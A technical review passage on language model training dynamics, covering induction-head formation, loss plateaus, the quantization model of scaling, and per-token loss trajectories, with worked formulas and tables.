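Small effects are easier to see with a second run for comparison. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) compared runs this way in *What Survives the Reset* to study pre-pretraining, a short phase of training on other data before the main one. They trained "donor" models on different material, replaced everything tied to the vocabulary, and then trained each donor on English alongside a baseline that started from random weights. All models had 127 million parameters, and each setup ran with three seeds.

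Results are in perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A donor trained on English reached a perplexity about 30 per cent below the baseline's, or 0.36 nats of loss. The advantage grew as the donor's induction heads became active in the new training phase, and disappeared as the baseline formed its own, between roughly 15 and 30 million words. A donor trained only on part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, rather than words showed the same pattern, with a peak advantage of 17 per cent.

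This also independently tests the formula of Aoyama and colleagues. With batches of 8 passages of 2,048 tokens, the formula predicts emergence at about 39 million tokens, or 27 million words. That falls within the period when the baseline formed its heads, but rather late, since the formula should mark the start. The prediction is still far more accurate than it was for the 2022 models.

The third kind of donor had learned Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of brackets in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one, but brackets of different types may cross. Its advantage peaked at about 15 per cent after 4 to 5 million words, when neither it nor the baseline had any induction heads. An advantage of about 5 per cent then remained up to 100 million words. The timing and the attention scores show that the early peak had a different cause from the part-of-speech donor's. Someone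 who saw only the loss curves might easily take the two for the same effect, since the part-of-speech donor's advantage peaked at a similar 17 per cent.

For the English donor, Fittschen and colleagues showed directly that the circuit was responsible for the head start. They copied the donor's first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into an otherwise random model, which recovered 79 per cent of the donor's advantage after 30 million words. The first layer with six random heads recovered 37 per cent. A circuit they wrote into the weights by hand, using measurements of the donor but none of its weights, recovered all of the advantage, so the head start did not come mainly from knowledge of English.

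But the benefit of having the circuit early was temporary. After 300 million words, the English donor was less than 1 per cent ahead of the baseline, which is within the noise, while the best Shuffle-Dyck donor was still 3 per cent ahead.

### The same phases without attention heads

Networks that work quite differently inside can also go through the same large changes in behaviour. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed 1,418 checkpoints of transformers and of two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, which process text recurrently and have no standard attention heads. At each checkpoint, they compared the model's word probabilities with simple statistics of its training data.

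In all the models, predictions first came to resemble the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of longer and longer sequences up to five words. The researchers also trained a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities they gave to individual words correlated between models at 0.93 or more.

A phase that appears in all three designs can't be evidence for a circuit that only one of them could build. The finding doesn't count against the link between induction heads and the 2022 bump, because these phases reflect statistics of the training data as a whole, whereas induction relies on text in the current context. However, a change in a model's predictions, even one that recurs in every run, may come from the order in which any network learns a language's statistics.

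The timing also suggests that these phases are separate from induction. Michaelov and colleagues found that models trained on about half a million tokens per step generally reached the phases in fewer steps than Pythia models, which were trained on about 2 million. The formula for induction heads gives the opposite order, with about 780 steps for the smaller batch (512 passages of 1,024 tokens) and 390 for Pythia. The two groups of models were trained on different text, so the comparison isn't clean, but it gives no reason to think that one event causes the other.

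## Why one mechanism can cause a drop and many make a smooth curve

A single mechanism can form quickly, as the name-suppressing head in Pythia 160M did, yet the average loss is smooth for nearly all of training. Theoretical work on much simpler networks helps explain both facts and gives a rough way to estimate which mechanisms should visibly affect the loss curve.

### Two weights multiplied together

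Sudden learning doesn't require attention or language. It already happens when a network's output depends on the product of two weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, in which each layer simply multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Under some simplifying assumptions, training a network with one hidden layer splits into separate problems, one for each relationship between inputs and outputs. In each problem, two weights a and b must reach a product of s, the strength of that relationship in the data. The error is ½(s − ab)², and gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

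da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab),

with training time t in suitable units.

The rate for a contains b as a factor because a change in a affects the output only after multiplication by b. If both weights start near zero, both grow very slowly. As they grow, each speeds up the other, until the product gets close to s and little error remains. If a and b are equal, their product u follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u),

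and the solution is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The table compares its error with that of a single weight w, which follows dw/dt = s − w. In both cases s is 1 and learning starts from 0.001.

| Time | Error with one weight | Error with a product of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.493 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.254 |
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

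The single weight learns fastest at the start. With the product, the error falls by only a tenth in the first two units of time, then by more than four fifths of its initial value in the next two.

The length of the plateau depends on where the weights start. The product takes 2.4 units of time to reach 10 per cent of its target if it starts at a thousandth, and 5.8 units if it starts at a millionth. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes 2.2 units in both cases. A relationship twice as strong gets through both stages in roughly half the time.

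Longer products make the contrast sharper. When both start at 0.001, a product of three weights at first grows about seven times more slowly than a product of two, but by the halfway point it grows slightly faster. Saxe and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network on one task and found similar curves, though they warn that the agreement probably depends on the task.

### Learning where to attend

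An attention head has a similar problem, because attending to the right token helps only if the model then makes good use of it. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo et al., 2025) studies this with a very small model. Its input is a list of T random vectors, and the correct output is a fixed linear function of the last one. The model has to learn the function and also learn to attend only to the last vector.

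1. At the start, attention is uniform. With 512 vectors, the relevant one gets 0.2 per cent of the attention, so the weights that compute the function improve very slowly.
2. Attention itself doesn't change at first, because the function weights are zero and attending elsewhere would make no difference to the output.
3. Once the function is partly right, more attention to the last vector reduces the error, so attention begins to shift.
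4. The shift gives the function weights a clearer signal. They improve faster, which in turn speeds up the shift in attention, and the loss drops.

For vectors with d dimensions, the plateau lasts approximately

(√d · T / 2) · ln(ε · √d · T),

where ε is the share of the initial loss that has to disappear before the plateau counts as over. Doubling the length of the list slightly more than doubles the plateau. Repeating the relevant vector B times shortens the plateau by about a factor of B, because the right positions then have B times as much attention from the start.

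The researchers then trained small transformers to recall associations. Each input lists pairs of tokens, then repeats the first token of one pair, and the model has to produce the second. Transformers usually solve this task with the induction circuit. The circuit's two attention patterns developed at the same time, with a single drop in the loss. The number of drops in a loss curve therefore doesn't show how many components have formed.

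Doubling the number of pairs made the model take 4.8 times as long to reach 5 per cent accuracy, while doubling the vocabulary made it take 1.7 times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the number of pairs matters so much because the model has to learn two attention patterns that depend on each other.

These results don't carry over directly to pretraining. In Pythia, strong previous-token heads appeared before strong induction, probably because knowing the previous token helps with ordinary text even without an induction head. Aoyama and colleagues also found that induction heads form in fewer steps when contexts are longer, whereas longer inputs caused a delay in the recall task. One likely reason is that the recall task has one answer per input, while a language model predicts every token, so a longer passage gives it more examples of repetition in each step. The feedback between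 attention and what the model does with it could still be the same in both settings, even if the timing differs.

### The three parts of Reddy's induction head

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, followed an induction head as it formed in a two-layer network with one attention head per layer and a classifier on top. The network read eight items, each followed by its label, then a ninth item of the same kind as one of the eight, and had to choose the ninth item's label from 32 possible labels. In the runs Reddy examined most closely, most sequences used new items with randomly assigned labels, so memorizing them would not help.

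Accuracy first rose slowly and then jumped to nearly 100 per cent. During the slow phase, the network learned to guess one of the eight labels in the context, which raised accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. The two attention patterns of the induction circuit appeared only when accuracy jumped.

Reddy reduced the process to three numbers. Here p is how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token, m is how strongly the second layer matches the ninth item to its earlier copy, and c is how well the classifier recognizes labels. With eight labels in the context and 24 others, the loss is

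ln(1 + 7e^(−z) + 24e^(−z′)), where

z = c(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 16), z′ = c·e^y/(e^y + 16) and y = m·e^p/(e^p + 8).

The 7 stands for the wrong labels in the context and the 24 for the labels outside it. All three numbers start at zero, where the loss is ln 32, or 3.47 nats. At that point, changing m has no effect because c is zero, and changing p has no effect because m is zero. The loss has a nonzero slope only in c, and that slope is shallow, at −0.044. Increasing c rules out the 24 absent labels, which by itself could bring the loss down to ln 8, or 2.08 nats. Once c is large enough, the loss starts to depend noticeably on m and then on p. Their effects multiply, and the loss falls steeply towards zero.

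Reddy tested whether the slow improvement before the drop matters by using only eight labels, all of them present in every context. The loss then has no slope in any direction at the start of training. In a simplified version of the network, only two of six runs learned the induction solution, and the other four settled slowly on a worse one. The full network also failed to learn it reliably. The slow improvement can therefore make the drop possible, even though neither of the circuit's attention patterns is visible yet.

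Large models may not need this preparation. Reddy points out that some use the same weights for reading and predicting tokens, which could align the classifier with the labels from the start. Large models may also use other mechanisms altogether.

### Plateaus at simpler solutions

The loss can also plateau at a good but incomplete solution. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, studied sequences in which each token depends probabilistically on the few tokens before it. The probabilities differ for every sequence, so the model has to estimate them from the context. A unigram solution counts how often each token has occurred so far. A bigram solution finds every earlier occurrence of the current token and counts what followed, much as an induction head does. A trigram solution does the same for the last two tokens.

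Suppose the trigram solution is best, but the model has reached the bigram one. Varre and colleagues proved that the gradient there is almost zero. The gradient for any weight is an average over the data of the error in the predicted probabilities times the weight's effect on the log of those probabilities. At the bigram solution, the heads that could read the token two places back are switched off, so a tiny change to any weight alters the prediction only in ways that depend on the last token. Given only the last token, the predictions are already right on average, so the errors cancel out.

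In an experiment with trigram data, the two heads in the first layer initially spread their attention evenly. Both then attended to the previous token, and the loss stayed level for a long time. When one head later switched to the token two places back, the loss dropped to the trigram level. In a similar run with data that required four-token patterns, the loss plateaued at the levels of the simpler solutions.

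Researchers can therefore use the height of a plateau to identify what a model has learned, if they can calculate the loss of each candidate solution. They can do this for artificial data, but nobody has a comparable list of solutions for natural text.

The proof applies in the limit of very long sequences and very large weights. It shows that training should slow down in some places, but not how long each plateau will last or what will end it.

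All these tasks have plateaus partly because they offer so little else to learn. In language pretraining, a model stuck on one skill can still be improving at thousands of others.

### Many drops in one curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that smooth loss curves are made of such separate improvements. They start from three assumptions:

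1. What a model learns comes in discrete pieces, called quanta, such as a fact or a skill. The model has either learned a quantum or it has not.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies with which the data require the quanta follow a power law.

If the quanta are ranked by frequency, the third assumption means that a randomly chosen token needs quantum k with probability

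p_k ∝ k^−(α+1), with α > 0.

Suppose each token needs one quantum, and that learning the quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a. After the model has learned the first n quanta, the remaining excess loss comes from all the rarer ones. Adding up their frequencies gives

average loss ≈ a + C · n^−α,

where C is a constant. This is a smooth power law in n, although every quantum arrives in a single jump.

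Michaud and colleagues extend this to training time by assuming that learning quantum k takes a number of steps proportional to 1/p_k. The number of quanta learned after S steps then grows as S^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as S^(−α/(α+1)). If α is 0.4, learning ten times as many quanta takes about 25 times as many steps, and the excess loss falls roughly as S^(−0.29).

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, joined this idea to the earlier one about products of weights. In their model, each skill is a product of two weights. The strength R of a skill, as a fraction of its final value, is

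R(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/R₀ − 1) · e^(−gpt)),

where R₀ is its starting strength, p is its frequency and g is a constant. A skill that is ten times rarer starts to rise ten times later and also takes ten times as long to rise.

Later drops therefore overlap more. With α = 0.4 and a starting strength of one thousandth, about five skills, including the tenth itself, pass their halfway points while the tenth skill rises from 10 to 90 per cent. For the hundredth skill, the number is about 45. The drops also get smaller, because each one affects fewer tokens. As a result, the curve may be uneven early in training but becomes smoother.

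Michaud and colleagues tested their model on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. In each, the network had to decide whether three particular bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. The most common subtask made up about 35 per cent of the data, and the rarest about 0.006 per cent. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, but the average loss across subtasks fell smoothly.

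Learning time scaled as p^−0.81 instead of the predicted p^−1, and the average loss fell with an exponent of 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. The first difference explains less than half of the second, since it would raise the loss exponent only to about 0.35. The fixed number of subtasks may account for some of the rest, because the formula assumes an endless supply of rarer ones.

Nam and colleagues predicted timing more successfully on a smaller version with five subtasks. A neural network learned one subtask 22 times more slowly than their basic model did, so they adjusted their formula to fit. With that single adjustment, the formula predicted when a network would learn each of the five subtasks.

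Both tests show that many drops can add up to a smooth curve when the data are built from separate skills, but they can't show that natural language is built this way. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined that question in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* by tracking individual tokens in large training runs. The next section covers their work.

### Tokens that need one skill or several

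Even the loss on a single token may not show a clear drop if predicting that token takes several skills. Borrowing terms from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if predicting it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. The loss on a monogenic token should drop once, while the loss on a polygenic token should fall in several smaller stages, which can look like gradual learning.

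"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" measures the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply between one model size and the next, but on most it improved at several sizes. Because the comparison is between finished models, it is only indirect evidence about what happens during training. There was only one run at each size, and the paper acknowledges that some of the sharp drops could be noise.

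The losses were also messier than in the artificial dataset. They did not cluster around two values, as they should if every token were simply solved or unsolved. Losses near zero were the most common but contributed very little to the average. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7 nats, so it mostly measures tokens that the model still predicts badly.

To look for quanta directly, the researchers grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly training on each one would change the smallest model's weights. Many groups had an obvious theme, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The researchers left out tokens that the model could predict by copying from the context, partly because these were so common that they might have crowded out tokens that depend on other skills.

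Group sizes followed a power law in rank with an exponent of −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08. This is weak support for the prediction, because the method's uncertainty is at least 0.2. On the artificial dataset, the method gave an exponent of about −1.1 when the correct value was −1.4.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the simple version, with one quantum per token, to explain why the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text is available. But the distinction matters for judging loss curves because, if most tokens are polygenic, a new circuit will usually lower the loss a little on many tokens instead of solving a few completely.

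### When a single drop shows

A drop caused by a new mechanism produces a bump in the average loss only if it is large and fast enough to make the second derivative of the loss negative. That is, it must bend the curve downwards by more than the background (the loss without the mechanism) bends it upwards.

Suppose a mechanism lowers the average loss by d nats in total, following a sigmoid:

loss(t) = background(t) − d · σ((t − t₀)/s), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

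Here t₀ is the midpoint of the drop and s is its scale in steps. The middle 80 per cent of the drop takes about 4.4s steps. The second derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ), and its largest value is 1/(6√3), or 0.096, when the drop is 21 per cent complete. The strongest downward bend is therefore 0.096 · d/s², and the curve stops being convex if

d > s² · / 0.096.

Suppose the background loss is 2 + 20 · t^(−0.3). Its second derivative is 7.8 · t^(−2.3), which is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ near step 5,000. With s = 250, the middle of the drop takes about 1,100 steps, and d must exceed 0.016 nats. The table shows how this works for two mechanisms at different speeds.

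| What the mechanism saves | Drop in average loss (d) | Scale (s) | Smallest d that breaks convexity | Bump? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats on 10% of tokens | 0.05 | 250 steps | 0.016 | Yes |
| 0.5 nats on 10% of tokens | 0.05 | 500 steps | 0.063 | No |
| 2 nats on 0.1% of tokens | 0.002 | 250 steps | 0.016 | No |
| 2 nats on 0.1% of tokens | 0.002 | 80 steps | 0.0016 | Yes |

How fast a mechanism forms matters more than how much it lowers the loss, because the threshold depends on the square of s. A mechanism that takes twice as long to form must lower the loss four times as much to produce a bump.

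The threshold also depends on when the mechanism forms. The background curve bends much more early in training, so at step 2,000 a drop with s = 250 would have to be at least 0.13 nats. Induction heads form at about that stage in Olsson and colleagues' small models, so their bump implies a very large reduction in loss. That is plausible, since the gain from context grew by at least 0.25 nats in the same window.

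Later mechanisms can be harder to see, even though the background is flatter. In the model of Nam and colleagues, later skills take longer to form. If s grows in proportion to training time, the threshold only halves between step 5,000 and step 50,000, while the typical drop becomes ten times smaller because a skill learned ten times later is ten times rarer. For example, a skill that saved 0.05 nats at step 5,000 would easily clear the threshold, but its counterpart at step 50,000 would save 0.005 nats and fall below the threshold of 0.008.

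The calculation also ignores noise. The loss in the K2-Horizon run fluctuated by roughly 0.012 nats from step to step, so a drop of 0.016 nats spread over a thousand steps would be invisible without heavy smoothing. Testing closely spaced checkpoints on the same text would avoid much of this noise.

The same run could have a bump on one plot and none on another, depending on the scale of the training-step axis. Many loss curves use a logarithmic scale for training steps, which makes the background in this example closer to a straight line. This lowers the threshold at step 5,000 from 0.016 to about 0.003 nats.

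### Where real training is less tidy

In the quantization model, a network keeps every quantum it learns, and no quantum makes any token harder to predict. Real circuits, such as induction heads and Pythia's name-copying heads, make some tokens easier to predict and others harder, so the d in the calculation is a net effect.

Learning may also be more gradual than Michaud and colleagues assume. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They note that language models typically improve gradually, and that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation than many hidden jumps. Both would produce a smooth average, so a smooth loss curve isn't evidence of abrupt changes underneath.

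What a model learns and when also depends on factors other than frequency. For induction heads, these include how reliable the repetition is and how long the input is.

Dependence between skills affects bumps most directly. The average loss is smooth only if drops are spread out in time, and Michaud and colleagues and Nam and colleagues treat skills as independent. But an induction head depends on an earlier head, and Reddy suggests that simple in-context skills may make more complex ones possible, in a cascade. If one new component allows ten skills to form at once, and each lowers the loss by 0.002 nats, the combined drop is 0.02 nats. With s = 250 at step 5,000, that is enough to make the loss curve non-convex, although none of the ten drops would be enough alone. A visible bump can therefore come from a group of mechanisms with a shared prerequisite, which is the alternative explanation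 that Olsson and colleagues found most compelling for their large models.

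## Loss trajectories of individual tokens

The losses of individual tokens can help show whether one mechanism or several caused a bump, because different mechanisms help predict different tokens. Researchers choose a set of tokens, each in a fixed passage, then run every checkpoint on those passages and record each chosen token's loss. This gives a table with one row per checkpoint and one column per token, like the one Olsson and colleagues used for their PCA.

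### Comparing the same tokens

Losses within a row vary widely. The loss might be 0.1 nats on a comma and 12 nats on a rare surname. If the standard deviation across tokens is 3 nats, the average over 10,000 independently chosen tokens has a standard error of 3/√10,000, or 0.03 nats. If researchers tested two checkpoints on separate samples of that size, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of about 0.042 nats, which is as large as many of the drops they might hope to find.

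If both checkpoints are tested on the same tokens, most of this spread cancels, because the rare surname is hard for both. The variance of the change in a token's loss is

Var(later − earlier) = 2σ²(1 − ρ),

where σ is the spread across tokens at each checkpoint and ρ is the correlation between the two checkpoints' losses. With σ = 3 and ρ = 0.99, the changes have a standard deviation of 0.42 nats, and their average has a standard error of 0.0042. Separate samples would need 100 times as many tokens to be as precise.

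Pairing removes only the error from sampling text. A checkpoint that falls in a loss spike will still look worse than it should.

Pairing also shows which tokens changed. In the earlier example where a circuit affected seven tokens in 10,000, the average loss fell by only 0.0015 nats, but the loss on each of the five repeated names fell by 3.4 nats. Those five would be easy to spot if the other 9,993 losses did not change.

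In practice they don't stay still. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained models with 14 to 472 million parameters and compared each token's loss at step t with its loss at step 2t. They measured how far the changes cancel out:

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓ| / Σ |Δℓ|,

where Δℓ is the change in one token's loss. D is 0 if every token moves in the same direction and 1 if the improvements and the setbacks cancel exactly. For the five repeated names and two broken patterns in the worked example, it is about 0.2.

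In the real models, D rose from 0.5 to 0.95 as the average loss abruptly began to fall more slowly, around step 5,000. The average size of a token's loss change fell only from 0.75 to 0.5 nats. The average loss changes by that size times (1 − D), so its improvement shrank from about 0.38 nats to 0.025. A typical token's loss was still changing by half a nat, but increases made up almost half of the total change.

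Some of this is noise, since random changes would also give a D close to 1, and D was lower when the two checkpoints were further apart. Mircea and colleagues think most of it is a real conflict, in which improving the predictions of some tokens makes others worse. Either way, a circuit's effect on a few tokens has to be distinguished from many other changes in loss.

### Tokens that rise, fall or stay put

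Early studies sorted tokens by whether their losses rose, fell or stayed level. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) followed about 100,000 tokens from books through the training of OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The study fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity across checkpoints and classed tokens with a significant slope as rising or falling. Tokens without one counted as stagnant if they started and ended within 5 per cent of their average perplexity, or about 0.05 nats of loss. Only around 60 per cent of tokens fell into any of these categories, and the rest fluctuated too much.

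When the loss on a token rose during training of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it often rose and then fell in larger models. Xia and colleagues looked for something these tokens had in common besides their trajectories, such as part of speech or position in the text, and found nothing obvious.

*Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) sorted about 320,000 tokens in a similar way while a model with about a billion parameters trained on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. The loss stayed low on 51 per cent of tokens, fell on 26 per cent, rose on 12 per cent and stayed high on 11 per cent. The model had already been through general pretraining, so these shares don't describe training from scratch. The model had presumably learned most of the low-loss tokens before the first measurement, and the switch to mathematics may have caused some of the rises.

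The best evidence that the ups and downs are more than noise comes from *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023). They trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, each time with different starting weights and text order, and tracked a million tokens across 222 checkpoints per run. Sudden rises and falls in a token's loss tended to recur in the other runs. The median token's trajectory in a second run was closer to its trajectory in the first than 99.93 per cent of other tokens' trajectories were.

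Part of that closeness is unsurprising, because a comma ends up with a low loss in every run and a rare name with a high one. A token's final loss had a correlation of 0.98 between runs. But the correlation was also 0.84 for when the model learned the token, and 0.79 for the total amount the token's loss rose during training.

If a sudden change recurs when the training text is reordered, the passages the model was just trained on can't be the cause. Chang and colleagues conclude that models can learn some things only after they have learned others. This fits the idea of circuits that depend on earlier components, although the researchers didn't look inside the models.

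### A learning time for every token

Wang and colleagues used token loss trajectories to explain the shape of the overall loss curve. Their study covers more than 110 training runs, with models from 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. They used most of the runs to compare finished models, varying the amount of text in 50 and the model size in 60. Their main evidence about what happens during training comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code.

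They fitted a sigmoid to the loss on each token:

ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))].

Here τ is the learning time (the midpoint of the drop), and Δ and λ are the drop's size and sharpness. This is the same curve as in the earlier calculation about bumps, with λ in place of 1/s, but applied to the loss on one token instead of the average loss.

The rate at which a token's loss falls is its learning pulse:

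−dℓ/dt = Δ · λ · σ · (1 − σ), with σ evaluated at λ(t − τ).

The pulse is close to zero for most of training, rises to a peak of Δλ/4 at the learning time, and then falls back toward zero. The area under it is Δ, the total drop in loss.

The average loss falls at the average of all these rates. If every pulse has roughly the same shape g and only the timing differs, then

−dL/dt ≈ ∫ p(τ) · g(t − τ) dτ,

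where p(τ) is the distribution of learning times. This is a convolution. It amounts to placing a copy of the same pulse at every token's learning time and averaging the copies, so the loss falls quickly when many tokens have their learning times close together.

The median drop was 0.815 nats, which makes the correct token about 2.3 times as probable. If 1 per cent of tokens have their learning times within a given thousand steps, and each drops by about that much, the average loss falls by roughly 0.008 nats. A bump would then be a cluster of learning times. To produce the drop of 0.05 nats in the earlier calculation, the model would have to learn about 6 per cent of all tokens during the bump, on top of those it would have learned then anyway.

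Wang and colleagues found that learning times roughly follow a power law, with fewer and fewer tokens learned as training goes on. When they combined this distribution with a single shared pulse, the result closely matched the actual slope of the loss curve. The same method worked when they replaced training time with the amount of data or model size. They quantify the match only for four much smaller runs, each with a 19-million-parameter model, where the reconstruction explained 95.5 to 98.8 per cent of the variance in the slope.

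They also tried an artificial task, arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, where they could control how common the hard examples were. When all lengths were equally common, the loss curve was closer to a straight line than to a power law. The mix of difficulties therefore affects the shape of the curve, at least on that task.

### How much the fit proves

The reconstruction is partly circular, because the learning times come from the same losses that it reproduces. If the sigmoids fit the individual tokens' losses reasonably well, their average slope must roughly match the slope of the average loss. A single shared pulse shape can also replace the individual ones, which is a stronger test, but the exact shape makes little difference to the total if the pulses are short compared with the whole run.

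The pulses are also similar partly because they are based on sigmoid fits. All sigmoids have the same shape apart from height and width, so the pulses will look alike once their centres are aligned. The average pulse for each of seven kinds of text, from code to general web pages, was almost identical in shape to the overall average. This shows that no kind of text had much wider or narrower pulses than the others, but it doesn't show that the original losses fell in a single step.

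A sigmoid fit also returns a learning time for a token whose loss falls gradually throughout training. In that case, the learning time is just when about half of that drop has happened.

*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* tracked individual tokens in training runs of OLMo 2 and found noisy trajectories with no obvious common shape. Power laws fitted a substantial fraction of the tokens well, whereas Wang and colleagues reject the idea that individual tokens follow power laws. Because the trajectories are so noisy, a power law and Wang and colleagues' curve may both fit many of the same tokens. Researchers could compare the two by fitting both to the same tokens and checking which better predicts checkpoints left out of the fit. Wang and colleagues have released a million trajectories that anyone could use for this test.

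The choice of tokens also matters. Wang and colleagues don't mention filtering tokens for their fits to real text, and they allowed for losses that rise. The example curves in their appendix are less representative, because they picked "high-signal" tokens from each stretch of training. In one comparison of two arithmetic runs, they kept only the 5,955 of 10,000 examples whose learning times fell within both runs. The order of learning correlated at 0.87 between the runs, but that figure excludes the other 40 per cent of examples.

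A single sigmoid can fit a token's loss curve well and still miss the event that matters for a circuit, because it cannot represent a loss that falls, rises and falls again. Chang and colleagues therefore used a more flexible curve with 25 straight segments. They picked out 269 tokens whose losses rose a lot during training but ended very low. For 92 per cent of these tokens, the loss suddenly rose by more than 1.7 nats before recovering. Such rises can be informative, as with "Potter" in the 2022 token comparison.

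Polygenic tokens, which depend on several skills, cause a similar problem. For example, the loss on a token might fall from 10.8 nats to 5 in the first thousand steps, as the model learns which words are common, and then from 5 to 3.5 when a circuit forms. The sigmoid can fit only one of these drops closely, and which one it fits depends partly on how many checkpoints cover each. If it fits the first, the learning time doesn't show when the circuit formed.

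### Training on text at the right time

Wang and colleagues also used learning times to speed up training. They estimated these times for a billion tokens using a 290-million-parameter reference model, then ranked samples of text by how many of their tokens had learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. From step 2,000 on, they trained on more of the highest-ranked samples and fewer of the lowest-ranked ones. The validation loss, measured on text kept out of training, fell 11 per cent faster than with the original mix.

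This shows that learning times can indicate which text will help a model at a given stage. It isn't strong support for the sigmoid, though, because the researchers got a similar speed-up of about 12 per cent in a second experiment, where they fitted power laws to the losses of whole samples and used them to choose the text for most of training.

The arithmetic task helps explain why this works. Adding examples that the model was about to learn brought many learning times forward but did not make the drops in loss steeper. Researchers can therefore move a group of drops by changing the data, without creating a new mechanism or making an existing one form more abruptly. If enough learning times moved into the same period, the average loss curve could bend too.

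### Repeated pairs of tokens

To use token losses as a sign of a particular circuit, researchers need to choose tokens that the circuit should help predict. For induction heads, the obvious choice is tokens that complete a repeated bigram (a pair of adjacent tokens that appeared earlier in the passage), such as the second "Berg" in a passage that repeats "Anna Berg". A sudden drop in loss on these tokens suggests, but does not prove, that induction heads have formed.

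Many repeated bigrams are common, so a model can learn to predict them without using the earlier mention. For example, "York" often follows "New". Suppose that between two checkpoints the probability of "York" rises from 0.05 to 0.30 at the first mention of New York in a passage and from 0.06 to 0.60 at the second. The loss on "York" falls by 1.8 nats at the first mention, where there was nothing to copy, and by 2.3 nats at the second. Only the additional 0.5 nats at the second mention suggests that the model has become better at using the first.

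The timing makes this confusion more likely. In the runs of Chang and colleagues, the models' predictions most resembled single-token frequencies at around step 1,000, and token-pair frequencies after that. Induction heads would start to form in such a run at about step 3,600, according to the formula of Aoyama and colleagues. The models' general knowledge of word pairs may therefore be improving shortly before the heads form, or while they form.

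Longer repeats are a better guide because a model is less likely to know a whole five-token sequence from general statistics. Li and Merrill (2026) used them in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* to compare a transformer, a recurrent network without attention, and a hybrid of the two, each with a billion parameters. For much of training, the transformer and the recurrent network had about the same average loss, but on tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, the recurrent network's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher than that of both models with attention. It made up for this by doing better than the transformer on nouns, verbs and other content words that didn't complete a repeat.

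The two networks are known to differ, and the difference shows up in the loss on a selected group of tokens but not in the average loss. The gap is small, though, as a network with no attention heads came within 0.2 nats of the transformer on these tokens. Predicting them well therefore doesn't prove that a network has induction heads. Li and Merrill call repeated sequences a weak proxy for copying, not direct evidence of a mechanism.

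Repeated random sequences are a cleaner test. Researchers already use them to compute the prefix-matching score, which measures attention, but they can also measure the loss on them. If a sequence consists of 50 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, repeated once, a model that ignores the context has an average loss of at least 10.8 nats per token. Any lower average loss in the second half must come from using the first half.

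Even then, the model may not be doing induction. It could be raising the probability of every token it has already seen, as the cruder copying heads in one-layer models do. Guessing evenly among the 50 earlier tokens would give a loss of 3.9 nats, a drop of 6.9 nats without induction. A good control is to shuffle the second half. The cruder strategy works just as well on the shuffled copy, but induction barely helps because almost no token is followed by the same token as before.

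| Tokens tested | Lower loss from general bigram knowledge? | Lower loss from favouring any earlier token? | Lower loss from induction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of a repeated bigram in ordinary text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random sequence repeated in the same order | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random sequence repeated in a shuffled order | No | Yes | Almost none |

The gap between the losses on the ordered and shuffled copies is therefore a much better sign of induction than the loss on repeated bigrams. But it can't distinguish the usual circuit from the alternative design seen in GPT-2, and it doesn't show how much induction helps with ordinary text. To measure that, researchers need natural passages, with the first occurrence of each bigram as a control.

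### What a shared learning time shows

Researchers without a particular circuit in mind could find tokens whose losses drop at the same time, then look for a mechanism that would explain the group, much as Olah did with the original bump.

However, the losses of many unrelated tokens will drop together. In Chang and colleagues' runs, token frequency explained 76 per cent of the variation in when the model learned a token. Adding the token's probability given the previous four tokens, the context length and several other features raised this only to 78 per cent. Two equally common tokens are therefore likely to have similar learning times even if the model predicts them in different ways. At the very least, a group of tokens should have learning times closer together than their frequencies would predict before their shared drop is treated as a sign of a circuit.

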